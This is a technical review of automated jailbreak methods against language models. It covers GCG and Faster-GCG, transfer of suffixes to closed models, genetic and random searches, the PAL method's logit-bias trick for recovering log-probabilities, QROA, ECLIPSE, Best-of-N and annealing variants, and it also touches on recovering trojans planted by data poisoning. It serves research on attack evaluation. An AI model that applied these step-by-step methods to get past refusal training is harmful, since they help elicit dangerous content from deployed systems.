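In *Faster-GCG*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) tested how accurately the gradient ranks candidate tokens in a language model. They optimised a one-token suffix for 100 steps and, at every tenth step, compared the gradient's ranking of 64 shortlisted tokens with the ranking by true loss. The two rankings scored 0.044 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

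That result covers only tokens the gradient had already shortlisted. It shows that the order within the shortlist is almost useless, but it doesn't show whether shortlisted tokens are better than tokens drawn at random from the whole vocabulary. GCG makes little use of the order because it samples uniformly from the shortlist.

Methods that follow the gradient more closely, such as the earlier PEZ and GBDA, did badly in the 2023 experiments. Both work with continuous quantities and convert the result to tokens. Zou and colleagues found it fairly easy to break a model by optimising embeddings directly, but the resulting embeddings usually match no real tokens, and public chat services accept only text. Most of the difficulty therefore comes from needing a suffix made of real tokens.

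### Results on open models

Zou and colleagues tested GCG on Llama-2-7B-Chat and on Vicuna-7B, an open model fine-tuned on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared. In the hardest task, the model had to output an exact harmful string, 16 tokens long on average. This task measures the search most cleanly because no judge is needed to determine success. PEZ and GBDA never succeeded at it. The table compares AutoPrompt and GCG, which each ran for 500 steps with 512 evaluations per step.

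| Task | AutoPrompt, Vicuna | GCG, Vicuna | AutoPrompt, Llama 2 | GCG, Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact string | 25% | 88% | 3% | 57% |
| One suffix per request | 95% | 99% | 45% | 56% |
| One suffix for all requests, tested on new ones | 98% | 98% | 35% | 84% |

The two methods differ only in whether a step considers one position or all of them, but their success rates on exact strings differ by 63 percentage points for Vicuna and 54 for Llama 2. The improvement came from better moves, as it did with the Lin–Kernighan algorithm. Both methods succeed nearly every time on ordinary requests to Vicuna, so results on that test don't show which method is better.

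GCG finds one suffix for many requests by summing the gradients and losses over 25 training requests. It starts with one request and adds another only when the current suffix works on all the earlier ones, which gave better results than optimising for all 25 at once. On Llama 2, the shared suffix succeeded on 88% of its own training requests, while suffixes tailored to single requests succeeded on 56%. This may be because a suffix for a single request can lower the loss by exploiting quirks of that request's target opening, whereas a shared suffix has to weaken refusal more generally.

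### Transfer to closed models

To attack closed models, Zou and colleagues optimised suffixes on the open model families Vicuna and Guanaco, then tested those suffixes on the closed models with 388 new requests.

| Closed model | Request alone | One suffix | Any of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
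| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

Each request in the last column had up to four attempts, so part of the increase comes from trying more often. Zou and colleagues also sampled eight replies from PaLM 2 each time and counted a success if any of them complied, which raised its rates. The rates in the middle column are still far above those for the bare requests on every model except Claude 2.

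Zou and colleagues suggest that transfer may have worked well on GPT-3.5 because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's replies and so partly resembled it. They warn against reading the lower success rates on newer models as proof that alignment training was making models more robust. They also suspect that a content filter in Claude's chat interface was blocking some requests before they reached the model.

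Li and colleagues repeated the test in the current version of their work, using suffixes optimised on Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model from February 2026. GCG's suffixes scored 4.1% on a preview of Gemini 3 Flash, 0.0% on GPT-5 mini and 16.0% on Claude Sonnet 4. These figures are not directly comparable with those from 2023, because the source model, the requests and the scoring all differ. They suggest that a suffix from one small open model is now a weak attack on most closed models.

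### A genetic search that reads only replies

Transfer is one way to attack a model whose gradients are hidden. *Open Sesame! Universal Black-Box Jailbreaking of Large Language Models* (Lapid, Langberg and Sipper, September 2023) describes another, a genetic algorithm that uses only the text of the target's replies. It maintains a population of 10, 20 or 30 suffixes, which start as random lists of tokens, and improves them over 100 generations.

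To measure a suffix's fitness, the program uses a separate model to embed the full text of each reply and of the affirmative reply the attacker wants. It then takes the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, which is higher when the texts are closer in meaning. Even two refusals receive slightly different scores if their wording differs. Because the aim is one suffix for all requests, the program averages the score over 50 training requests and draws a fresh set each generation. A suffix's rank can therefore change because the new requests are easier or harder.

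Each generation produces the next in four stages:

1. Copy the fittest fifth of the population unchanged, so that the best strings survive.
2. To choose a parent, draw two suffixes at random and take the fitter.
3. Cut two parents at the same random point and swap the parts after it. If the parents are a1 a2 a3 a4 and b1 b2 b3 b4, a cut in the middle gives a1 a2 b3 b4 and b1 b2 a3 a4.
4. Mutate the offspring by replacing tokens at random positions with random ones.

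Like the Metropolis rule, the second stage favours good strings without excluding weaker ones. When two different suffixes are drawn from a population of ten, the fittest of the ten becomes the parent in 20% of draws, the fifth fittest in 11% and the least fit in none. This preference stays the same throughout the run, whereas annealing becomes stricter as it cools. The third stage has no counterpart in annealing, which follows a single string. Swapping parts between parents helps if half of a good suffix is useful by itself, but it stops both suffixes from working if their tokens work only in combination.

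Lapid and colleagues ran the search against Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat, using three embedding models and three suffix lengths. They tested the suffixes on the 30% of requests held out from the search. Average success rates for the three embedding models ranged from 94.0% to 95.5% on Vicuna and from 97.8% to 98.7% on Llama 2.

These rates may not be comparable with GCG's. Llama 2 was easier to attack than Vicuna here, whereas Zou and colleagues found it harder. Even with no suffix, Llama 2 passed the success test on 16.3% of requests, compared with 0.6% for Vicuna. The test counts a reply as a success if it begins with the target phrase and contains none of five refusal phrases. Lapid and colleagues also instructed the model to open with an affirmative phrase if it knew the answer and a negative one if it did not, so a reply could pass by following that instruction, whatever came next.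 *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025), which also tries adding annealing to GCG, found that checking a reply's opening substantially overstated success compared with using GPT-4o as a judge.

The size of the search is another warning sign. A population of 10 over 100 generations produces at most 1,000 suffixes, and it did about as well as a population three times as large. With 20-token suffixes and one of the embedding models, Llama 2's rate was 99.4% at all three population sizes. Either suffixes that pass this test are very common, or the test is too easy to show the benefit of a longer search. Testing the same number of random strings would help decide between these explanations.

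### What each evaluation costs

One GCG evaluation takes a single forward pass over the request, the suffix and the target opening. Because the opening is fixed in advance, that pass gives the probabilities of all its tokens. An evaluation in the genetic search takes one forward pass for each token of the model's reply, and then a run of the embedding model on that reply. GCG also needs backward passes, but they add little computation because there is only one for every 512 evaluations.

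The totals also measure different things, since GCG's 256,000 evaluations produce a suffix for one request, while the genetic search makes 50,000 to 150,000 queries, depending on the population size, to produce one suffix for all the requests. GCG's search over 25 requests is a closer comparison. It could take up to 6.4 million loss calculations if all 25 were in use from the start, but it tries only 256,000 different changes, while the genetic search tries at most 3,000 suffixes.

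A genetic search against a closed model also sends every attempt to the model's provider, which could notice tens of thousands of harmful requests ending in nonsense. A transfer attack sends the provider only the finished suffix.

### Making GCG cheaper

Li and colleagues designed Faster-GCG to reduce GCG's 256,000 evaluations per request. It uses 32,000 because it tests 64 strings instead of 512 at each of 500 steps. It makes three changes so that the smaller batch is enough.

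First, it adds to each gradient estimate a penalty proportional to the distance between the old and new embeddings. In the example with the loss (v − 1)², a penalty above 2 per unit of distance ranks the token at v = 1 ahead of the one at v = 3. On the language model, the penalty raised the agreement between estimated and true rankings from 0.044 to 0.285.

Second, it samples higher-ranked tokens more often. It chooses the token of rank r from a shortlist of K with a probability proportional to (K + 1 − r)^(1/τ). With the values Li and colleagues used, the second token is 73% as likely to be chosen as the first, and the tenth about 4% as likely. They call τ a temperature, but unlike the annealing temperature, it stays constant during the run and affects which strings the program tests, not whether it accepts them.

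Third, the program records every suffix it tests and never tests one twice. Only about 6% of evaluations in plain GCG were repeats, but removing the record from Faster-GCG while keeping the other two changes raised the average final loss on Llama 2 from 0.268 to 0.563 and cut the success score from 66.0% to 42.2%. That was worse than plain GCG with the same batch size, which scored 58.2%. This is probably because a search that strongly prefers the top-ranked tokens keeps proposing the same few strings. The record prevents this, and in the four-string example it would force the search to move from B to C. A record of past strings can thus partly replace the random acceptance used in other searches.

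The eightfold saving comes from comparing the methods at different budgets on Llama 2:

| Method | Evaluations | Final loss | Success score | Time per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 32,000 | 0.350 | 58.2% | 7 minutes |
| GCG | 256,000 | 0.247 | 65.5% | 49 minutes |
| Faster-GCG | 32,000 | 0.268 | 66.0% | 7 minutes |
| Faster-GCG | 256,000 | 0.244 | 67.2% | 49 minutes |

Faster-GCG matches the full GCG run with an eighth of the evaluations. But GCG loses only about seven points when its evaluations are cut by the same factor, so using 256,000 was more a choice than a requirement. With the larger number of evaluations, the two methods perform almost equally well. The success score is the average grade from two model judges. For each request, it uses the best result from the ten suffixes with the lowest loss, so it is higher than the success rate for a single attempt.

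Across five open models with 32,000 evaluations each, GCG averaged 65.8% and Faster-GCG 69.5%. Li and colleagues' main result, 78.1%, comes from a variant with a longer string, which may also go before the request.

Other improvements to GCG were less dependable in their tests. I-GCG, which starts from a suffix that has already worked, scored 89.6% on Llama 2 but did worse than plain GCG on the other four models. A version that screens candidates with the much smaller GPT-2 cut the time for a full-sized run from 49 minutes to 12, but it scored 56.8%, less than GCG scored with an eighth of the evaluations. Llama 2 has been the usual test model since 2023, and the I-GCG result shows that a ranking on Llama 2 can be a poor predictor of the ranking on other models. Researchers studied this problem in 2026 with wider comparisons at equal compute.

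*The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* reports that GCG also worked directly on GPT-OSS-20B, a newer open reasoning model from OpenAI, and succeeded more often with coding requests than with standard safety tests. Reasoning can make the search harder, however. When Li and colleagues switched on the reasoning mode of Qwen3.5-4B, so that the model worked through a request before answering, GCG's score dropped from 77.9% to 30.5% and Faster-GCG's from 78.7% to 32.6%.

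## Random search and query-only attacks in 2024

GCG needs a model's weights, and the genetic search of Lapid and colleagues needs tens of thousands of full replies. In April 2024, Andriushchenko and colleagues reported near-perfect success with a search that needs neither. It uses one log-probability per query and keeps a change only if it raises that value. Other attacks published in 2024 used less information, and some used only the text of replies. The results in this section are for models from 2023 and 2024, which newer ones have since replaced.

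### One log-probability per step

The attack starts from a template written by hand. It contains a set of rules about how the model should answer, followed by the request and the suffix. Andriushchenko and colleagues refined the rules one by one on GPT-3.5 Turbo. They adapted the template to some of the other models, but never to individual requests. The search then changes only the suffix:

1. Start from a suffix of a set length, and read the log-probability that the reply begins with a chosen word, usually "Sure".
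2. Pick a random position and replace a few neighbouring tokens.
3. Read the log-probability again. If it has risen, keep the new suffix, and otherwise go back to the old one.
4. Return to step 2 until the attack succeeds or the run reaches 10,000 iterations. After a failed run, start again, up to ten times.

Zou and colleagues had considered a loss on the first token too loose. The template compensates by laying out the form of the whole reply, so it guides the model beyond the first word. But with 60-token suffixes, the model often began with "Sure" and then answered an unrelated request. Longer suffixes also reached lower log-probabilities on average, even though they gave the search more tokens to adjust. In short runs on Gemma-7B, suffixes of about 25 tokens worked best.

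This procedure is simulated annealing with the temperature fixed at zero, except that it rejects ties. Ties should be rare when the loss is a log-probability with many decimal places.

This kind of search can get stuck when no small change improves the suffix. Replacing several tokens at once can sometimes get it past that point, and restarting gives it another chance to begin from a better suffix. Andriushchenko and colleagues also used what they call self-transfer. They first ran the search on an easier request, then used the suffix it found as the starting point for harder ones.

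On OpenAI's models, the search sometimes accepted worse strings by accident because the reported log-probabilities were noisy. Andriushchenko and colleagues sent GPT-4 Turbo the same query 1,000 times, with the sampling temperature at zero and a fixed random seed, and the log-probabilities still varied. Suppose the current string has a true log-probability of −6.0 and a candidate has −6.2. If the candidate's reported value is −5.9, the search accepts it. The program may then compare later candidates with −5.9 and reject some that are actually better than the accepted string. Annealing also accepts worse strings, but it controls the rate and lowers it over time. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that the noise made their search less effective, though it still largely succeeded.

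### A perfect score on 50 requests

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested 50 harmful requests and counted a success only when GPT-4, acting as judge, gave the reply 10 out of 10. They reported 100% success on these models:

- Llama-2-Chat with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and Llama-3-Instruct-8B
- Gemma-7B, Vicuna-13B, Mistral-7B, Phi-3-Mini and Nemotron-4-340B
- R2D2-7B, which its developers had trained to resist GCG
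- GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o
- Claude 2.0, 2.1, 3 Haiku, 3 Sonnet, 3 Opus and 3.5 Sonnet

GPT-4 Turbo came close, at 96%.

Only some of these results came from random search. The template alone succeeded on every request against GPT-3.5 Turbo and Nemotron, so no search was needed. The Claude models did not provide log-probabilities, so they could not be searched directly. For most of them, the 100% came from prefilling, an interface feature that let users write the beginning of the model's reply. Prefilling imposes the opening that a suffix search tries to make likely.

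If the 50 requests were a random sample from a larger set, a perfect score would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as 94%. The measured rate also depends on the judge. Across ten of the models, GPT-4 and Llama-3-70B both rated every attack successful, while phrase matching gave success rates of 90% to 98% and the safety classifier Llama Guard 2 gave 86% to 98%. Phrase matching is a weak check here because the template discourages the wording of refusals.

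The judges made their clearest mistakes on Claude 2.1, which sometimes wrote the requested opening and then copied the template's outline without filling it in. GPT-4 scored these empty replies 10 out of 10, and phrase matching also counted them as successful attacks. Andriushchenko and colleagues checked all the replies by hand and found a significant number of such errors only for Claude 2.1. They also note that even a reply that deserves a 10 may not be useful to an attacker.

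### What the template, the starting string and the search contributed

The experiments that add one component at a time show more about the search than the headline result does. The table shows success rates under the GPT-4 judge, and a dash means Andriushchenko and colleagues reported no figure. "Starting string" means a suffix found on an easier request.

| Model | Template alone | Template and search | Template, search and starting string |
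|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-Instruct-8B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-2-Chat-7B | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Gemma-7B | 20% | 84% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B, shortened template | 70% | 100% | – |
| Phi-3-Mini | 90% | 100% | – |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 28% | – | 96% |
| GPT-4o, rewritten template | 72% | – | 100% |
| R2D2-7B, standard template | 8% | – | 12% |
| R2D2-7B, template with an example | 90% | 100% | – |

The search contributed most on Llama-3-8B, where it raised the success rate from 0% to 100% without a special starting string. On Llama-2-7B, it succeeded on only half of the requests, and adding the starting string raised this to 100%. On Phi-3-Mini, the template alone accounted for nearly all of the successes. For GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, the experiments added the search and the starting string together, so their separate effects are unknown.

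A poor template can make random search nearly useless. The standard template never worked on GPT-4o, and adding random search did not help significantly. A rewritten template succeeded on 72% of requests without any search. R2D2 had learned to refuse a request followed by a strange suffix, and the search barely affected it until Andriushchenko and colleagues switched to a differently structured template that included an example of a compliant answer. On both models, the largest improvement came from changing the template by hand, and random search added the rest.

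The starting string also explains much of the attack's speed. On Llama-3-8B, 4,000 iterations took 20.9 minutes on a single A100 GPU. With a good starting string, fewer than 10% of requests needed that many iterations, and most needed fewer than 200, which take about a minute at the same pace. A full GCG run uses 256,000 evaluations, but comparing the two counts overstates random search's advantage, since the 200 iterations exclude the search for the starting string and the human work on the template. GCG can also evaluate many candidates at once, whereas each iteration of random search depends on the result of the previous one.

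Two more experiments would have helped: applying the starting string to new requests without further search, and running the search without the template. Andriushchenko and colleagues observed that such a string often transfers unchanged, so some of the success they attribute to later searches may not have required them. Sitawarin, Mu and colleagues (2024) came close to the second experiment in *PAL*, with a plain random search they call RAL. It succeeded on 26% of requests to Llama-2-7B within 25,000 queries, compared with 50% for random search with the template. The requests, judges and loss functions differ, so the gap is only a rough guide to how much the template helps.

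Andriushchenko and colleagues transferred suffixes found on GPT-4 to Claude models and compared the results with those of the template alone. With one attempt per request and the whole prompt in a single message, adding the suffix raised the success rate from 2% to 86% on Claude 3 Sonnet and from 14% to 78% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It made no useful difference on Claude 2.0. When they moved the rules into the system prompt, which sets a model's general instructions, the template succeeded 92% of the time alone and 90% with the suffix. Neither version worked on Claude 3 Opus.

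Repeated attempts account for part of the transfer results. On Claude 2.0, with the whole prompt in a single message, the success rate rose from 2% after one attempt to 12% after ten and 48% after 100. If every request had a 2% chance of success on each attempt, 87% would have succeeded within 100 attempts. The actual rate was lower, probably because some requests were much harder than others.

Better moves also helped random search in a related task, a 2024 competition to recover secret suffixes, or trojans. The organisers had planted one in each of five versions of Llama-2-7B by poisoning the training data. A vocabulary of 32,001 tokens allows more than 10^22 strings of five tokens, too many for a blind search. Andriushchenko and colleagues guessed that training had moved the embeddings of the trojan's tokens unusually far. By comparing the five models, they cut the candidates to between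 33 and 62 tokens for four of them and 480 for the fifth. With 62 tokens, there are fewer than a billion five-token strings. Random search on these shortlists won the competition, although the submitted entry also used gradients for some models. The search used the same simple acceptance rule throughout, but making the shortlists required access to the weights.

### A random search mislabelled as annealing

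Du, Fang and colleagues (2026) later described the random search as simulated annealing. In *TrapSuffix*, they tested a defence against five suffix attacks, including one they call JSAA, which they write "performs simulated annealing over candidate suffixes". For JSAA they cite the paper by Andriushchenko and colleagues, and the letters match the title words "Jailbreaking", "Simple", "Adaptive" and "Attacks".

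The label "simulated annealing" is wrong because the algorithm in the cited paper has no temperature or cooling schedule and never accepts a string it has scored as worse. Du and colleagues do not list a temperature among JSAA's settings either, so nothing suggests that they added annealing themselves.

Their tests would lead a reader who trusted the mistaken label to conclude that annealing beats gradient search by 78 percentage points on Llama-3-8B. Without a defence, JSAA succeeded on 94% of requests to Qwen-2.5-7B, 85% to Llama-3-8B and 77% to Vicuna-13B, while GCG, which uses gradient search, succeeded on 28%, 7% and 71%.

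These figures may also be weak evidence about random search. Du and colleagues allowed five attempts of five optimisation iterations each. If an iteration is one change to the suffix, as in the original algorithm, the program tried at most 25 changes per request. Most requests in the original experiments took up to 200 changes, even with a good starting string. The template and the initial suffix probably produced most of JSAA's success.

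### A surrogate model in place of gradients

Random search ignores one thing an attacker without the target's weights can still use, which is the gradient of a different model. PAL, the main method of Sitawarin and colleagues, takes its gradients from an open model, called the proxy, and its final decisions from the closed target. Each step has four parts:

1. Compute the gradient on the proxy and sample 128 candidate suffixes, as GCG does.
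2. Compute the proxy's loss for each one and keep the best 32.
3. Query the target with those 32 and compute the target's loss.
4. Move to the candidate with the lowest loss on the target.

The search starts from a suffix that already works on the proxy, so it amounts to a transfer attack that continues with feedback from the target. It can also fine-tune the proxy on the target's replies to make the two models more alike. The method depends on this similarity, because a proxy that ranks strings differently will filter out good candidates before they are tested on the target. Sitawarin and colleagues expected many open models to resemble closed ones, partly because developers train open models on closed models' outputs.

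The target's loss was hard to obtain. OpenAI's interface listed log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, and an affirmative first word is rarely among them when the model is about to refuse. The interface also let users add a constant b to the score of a chosen token. Sitawarin and colleagues queried the model once normally and once with the constant added to the target token y, which pushed it into the top five. They could then recover its ordinary log-probability:

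log p(y) = log p′(y) − log p′(1) + log p(1) − b

In this formula, p is a probability in the first query, p′ is a probability in the second, and 1 stands for the most likely token in the first. The difference between the first two terms is the gap between the two tokens' scores after y receives its bonus. Subtracting b removes the bonus, and adding log p(1) converts the result back into a log-probability. With invented log-probabilities of −0.22, −1.72 and −0.10 and a bonus of 10, the result is −8.6, or a probability of about 0.02%. OpenAI later blocked this method.

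The calculation needs up to two queries for each token of the target opening. With an 18-token opening and 32 candidates, a step can take 1,152 queries, and at that rate a budget of 25,000 allows only 21 steps. PAL saves queries by dropping a candidate as soon as the model's own next word departs from the target. If the target is "Sure, here is a good first move" and the model would start with "I", PAL drops the candidate without spending queries on the remaining words.

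PAL succeeded on 48% of requests to Llama-2-7B, compared with 26% for RAL. RAL replaces the proxy's guidance with random changes, so the difference is a fair estimate of how much the proxy's gradients help. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, Sitawarin and colleagues report a success rate of 84% in their abstract and 74% in their introduction. They report an average cost of $0.88 per success, whereas a full GCG run of 256,000 queries would have cost $18 for one request, even if the interface had supported it.

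### Scoring the text of replies

When a model returns only text, the search has no log-probability to maximise. In *Towards Universal and Black-Box Query-Response Only Attack on LLMs with QROA*, Jawad, Chenik and Brunel (2024) instead use scores from a second model, a classifier based on RoBERTa. They send the request and suffix to the target, and the classifier scores the reply from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). The target samples its replies at random, so the same suffix can score differently each time, and the search tries to maximise the average.

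They treat this as a bandit problem, named after a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. Each suffix is a machine and each query is a pull. A standard strategy, called the upper confidence bound, gives every machine an index and picks the highest. In its usual form,

index = average reward so far + c × √(log N / n)

where N is the total number of pulls, n is the number of pulls of this machine, and c sets how much to explore. Suppose one suffix has averaged 0.30 over ten queries and another scored 0.25 on its only query. With c = 0.5, the indices are about 0.54 and 1.02, so the search tries the second suffix again, although its average is lower. Annealing also moves to strings that look worse, but it decides by chance and by the size of the loss. The bandit strategy favours strings it knows little about.

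There are too many possible suffixes to test them all, so QROA trains a small neural network to predict a suffix's score from earlier results. The network starts from the token embeddings of an open model such as GPT-2. In each round, QROA generates many random variants of a promising suffix and uses the network's predictions to choose which ones to send to the target model. PAL's proxy filters candidates in a similar way, but QROA's network is trained only on results from the attack.

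Jawad and colleagues count a request as broken if its best suffix works in at least 20% of repeated trials, typically 30. The table shows how this measure changed with the number of queries per request.

| Queries | Vicuna-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-2-7B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 50% | 42% | 16% | 66% | 24% |
| 15,000 | 68% | 70% | 20% | 86% | 38% |
| 30,000 | 84% | 74% | 24% | 92% | 44% |

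Their abstract reports success rates above 80% and names Llama 2 and GPT-4 among the models, but the success rate on Llama 2 never exceeded 24% in these results. Increasing its budget sixfold raised the rate by eight percentage points. Even a high score doesn't guarantee reliable suffixes, because the score could reach 80% when a single attempt worked only 16% of the time.

A second version, QROA-UNV, looks for one suffix that works on many requests. Jawad and colleagues optimised the suffix on 20 requests and tested it on 50 new ones, where it scored 92% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 68% on GPT-4 Turbo, 44% on GPT-4o-mini and 25% on Llama 2. Some of these figures should be read with caution, since 25% of 50 requests is not a whole number. They also describe QROA as the first black-box attack to optimise suffixes, but Lapid and colleagues had already done this in 2023 with a genetic search that used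 only the model's replies.

A language model can also propose the changes. *An Optimizable Suffix Is Worth A Thousand Templates* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced ECLIPSE, in which an attacking model receives the request, a description of the task and up to ten earlier suffixes with their scores, then writes eight new suffixes. A RoBERTa classifier scores the target's replies, and the process repeats for up to 50 rounds, or 400 prompts per request. By default, the target model also serves as the attacking model.

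ECLIPSE shows its attacker model a set of earlier suffixes, half of them the best so far and half chosen at random. Jiang and colleagues include the random half to keep the search from settling too early on one kind of suffix, which is also the purpose of random acceptance in annealing. Unlike GCG's suffixes, most of ECLIPSE's are readable and related to the request. They may succeed because of what they mean, so ECLIPSE's results are weak evidence about searches over arbitrary tokens.

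ECLIPSE averaged a 92% attack success rate across three open models and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Jiang and colleagues report that this is 2.4 times the rate for GCG, which had 256,000 candidates per request. ECLIPSE stops at the first reply whose score passes a threshold, so it tends to count the classifier's false positives as successes. If the classifier wrongly passed one harmless reply in 200, and its errors were independent, 400 harmless replies would produce a false success 87% of the time. A fair test also needs a baseline of 400 replies to each request without a suffix, because Nguyen and colleagues got Llama 2 to comply with half of their harmful requests by sampling 100 replies to each with no suffix.

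GASP (Basani and Zhang, 2024) also has a language model write readable suffixes and a judge score the replies. It chooses among the suffixes by Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the scores so far and predicts the score of each untested point, with a margin of uncertainty. It then tests the point that looks most worthwhile. Bayesian optimisation works best on continuous quantities, so GASP searches a space of embeddings instead of swapping tokens one by one. It uses the results to train the model that writes the suffixes.

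Best-of-N, introduced in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024), uses no such guidance. It sends random variations of the whole request, made for example by scrambling letters or changing capitals, until a judge accepts a reply, and no attempt influences the next. With up to 10,000 variations per request, Hughes and colleagues reported 89% success on GPT-4o and 78% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If each variation had the same independent 1-in-5,000 chance of success, 10,000 variations would break a request 86% of the time.

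## Annealing added to suffix search in 2025

Two groups added annealing to suffix search in 2025, but both built on GCG, which needs the model's weights. The better documented method, T-GCG, appeared in August, and its results do not establish a gain over plain GCG. None of the query-only attacks of 2024 lowered an annealing temperature during the search. Literature searches have found no test of annealing in suffix search without gradients, so its value there can so far be judged only by reasoning.

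### A side experiment in 2024

Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tried annealing in *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling*, a paper mainly about probe sampling, which reduces the computation GCG needs. A small draft model scores every string in a batch, and the target model scores a random sixteenth of them. The more closely the two rankings agree, the fewer of the draft model's top-ranked strings the target model then scores.

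They tested both ideas on AdvBench, the collection of harmful requests and strings that Zou and colleagues had released with GCG. For requests, they counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. The results for Llama-2-7B-Chat were as follows:

| Method | Exact string | One suffix per request | One suffix for all, new requests | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 57% | 69% | 84% | 9.2 |
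| GCG with annealing | 55% | 68% | 88% | 2.7 |
| Probe sampling | 69% | 81% | 93% | 2.6 |
| Probe sampling with annealing | 64% | 74% | 91% | 1.6 |

With 100 requests, a success rate near 69% has a standard error of almost five percentage points, so the first two rows are indistinguishable. The four-point gain for a shared suffix is also small, and the same comparison on Vicuna showed a drop from 98% to 94%. Zhao and colleagues call the success rates comparable.

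They suggest that probe sampling beat GCG because it adds randomness to a greedy search. Annealing also adds randomness, but it did not raise GCG's success rate on single requests, and all three rates on Llama 2 were lower when they combined it with probe sampling. Either probe sampling's advantage comes from something else, or some kinds of randomness help more than others.

The reduction in time is harder to interpret. An acceptance rule applies to losses already computed, so it cannot by itself reduce the computation per step. But that computation fell to a quarter when Zhao and colleagues added annealing, so they must also have scored fewer strings or changed the step in some other way. They give no acceptance rule, temperature or cooling schedule that would explain the reduction, and they do not compare their method with plain GCG using a quarter of the computation. Li and colleagues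 later found that plain GCG lost only about seven points on Llama 2 when they cut its evaluations to an eighth, so the reduction may have little to do with annealing.

### A temperature for choosing tokens

*The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, by Yuting Tan and colleagues at Hydrox AI, gives the full formulas for its method, T-GCG. Tan and colleagues argue that GCG often gets trapped at poor strings because it is too greedy. T-GCG therefore makes two of GCG's choices at random, with a temperature controlling each.

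GCG shortlists the tokens with the best gradient estimates at each position. T-GCG instead gives every token in the vocabulary a probability and draws 256 tokens for each position. The probability of drawing token j is

P(j) = exp(−g(j)/T1) / [sum over all tokens m of exp(−g(m)/T1)]

where g(j) is the gradient entry for token j, and a more negative entry predicts a larger fall in the loss. The token temperature T1 follows a geometric cooling schedule:

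T1 = 0.01 × 0.96^t

where t is the number of steps so far. It halves about every 17 steps. Suppose the entries for two tokens differ by 0.02. At the start, the better token is exp(2), or about 7.4, times as likely as the other. After 17 steps it is about 55 times as likely, and by step 100 the ratio exceeds 10^50.

Tan and colleagues don't say whether the program can draw the same token more than once, and the effect of such a low temperature depends on this. If it can, almost all 256 draws will give the top token, leaving effectively one replacement for each position. The search would then depend heavily on the exact order of the gradient estimates, and Li and colleagues found that order almost useless within GCG's shortlist. If the program can't repeat a token, the draws approach GCG's ordinary shortlist as the temperature falls.

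Plain GCG already builds its batch at random, and T-GCG keeps that step and adds more randomness before and after it. Tan and colleagues therefore overstate the contrast when they describe the corresponding stages of plain GCG as "fully deterministic".

### A temperature for choosing the next suffix

Once it has the true loss of every string in the batch, GCG moves to the string with the lowest loss. T-GCG usually favours that string but can pick another. For candidate b, the probability is

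P(b) = exp(−Δ(b)/T2) / [sum over the batch of exp(−Δ(m)/T2)]

where Δ(b) is the loss of candidate b minus the lowest loss in the batch. The suffix temperature is

T2 = α × loss

where α is a constant. At a loss of 1 and α = 0.005, T2 is 0.005. A candidate 0.01 worse than the best then has exp(−2), or 14%, of the best one's weight. Doubling α to 0.01 raises that to 37%.

These weights are relative, so the chance of choosing the best string also depends on the rest of the batch. Tan and colleagues used batches of 100. If the loss is 1 and the other 99 strings are all 0.01 worse than the best, T-GCG picks the best only 7% of the time at α = 0.005. If they are all 0.05 worse, it picks the best more than 99% of the time at α = 0.005 but only 60% at α = 0.01. Doubling α can therefore turn a nearly greedy search into one that often passes over its best candidate.

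T2 falls only when the loss falls, rather than following a set cooling schedule. A search that stalls at a high loss therefore stays relatively hot, and one that moves to a worse string warms up again. This could help a stalled search escape, but it also means that a longer run is not guaranteed to settle.

Xiao (2026), in *TACS*, also argues that always keeping the candidate with the lowest current loss is short-sighted, but adds an estimate of each candidate's room for improvement instead of choosing at random.

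### Why this is not the Metropolis rule

The Metropolis rule compares a proposed string with the current one and may keep the current one, whereas T-GCG compares the strings in a batch with one another and cannot keep the current string.

Suppose the current loss is 1.00 and a batch contains three strings with losses of 1.50, 1.51 and 1.60. With T2 = 0.005, T-GCG moves to the string at 1.50 about 88% of the time and to the one at 1.51 about 12% of the time. Either move raises the loss by at least 0.50. At the same temperature, the Metropolis rule would accept a rise of 0.50 with probability exp(−100), so the search would almost certainly keep the current string.

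Plain GCG would also move to 1.50. The Metropolis rule would make GCG stricter, whereas T-GCG makes it more permissive. As the suffix temperature approaches zero, T-GCG comes to choose the same suffix as GCG.

T-GCG is therefore a test of annealing only in a broad sense. It is a white-box method because it computes token probabilities from gradients. Its rule for choosing a suffix needs only losses, so a grey-box program could use the rule on randomly built batches, but Tan and colleagues did not test that version.

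### No established gain on Llama-3.2-1B

Tan and colleagues compared T-GCG with plain GCG on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, using requests from AdvBench. Each run took 200 steps and evaluated 100 candidates per step. The total of 20,000 evaluations was less than a twelfth of the number in a full GCG run in 2023. They limited the evaluations to keep the experiments feasible and hoped that T-GCG's exploration would make up for the smaller number.

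They repeated the attack on each request ten times with different random seeds. They judged each reply in two ways, by looking for refusal phrases and by asking GPT-4o whether it was harmful. Standard deviations are in brackets.

| Method | Success by refusal phrases | Success by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 68.7% (5.1) | 39.9% (3.2) |
| T-GCG, α = 0.005 | 73.6% (4.8) | 37.8% (5.3) |
| T-GCG, α = 0.01 | 66.9% (3.6) | 31.8% (3.8) |

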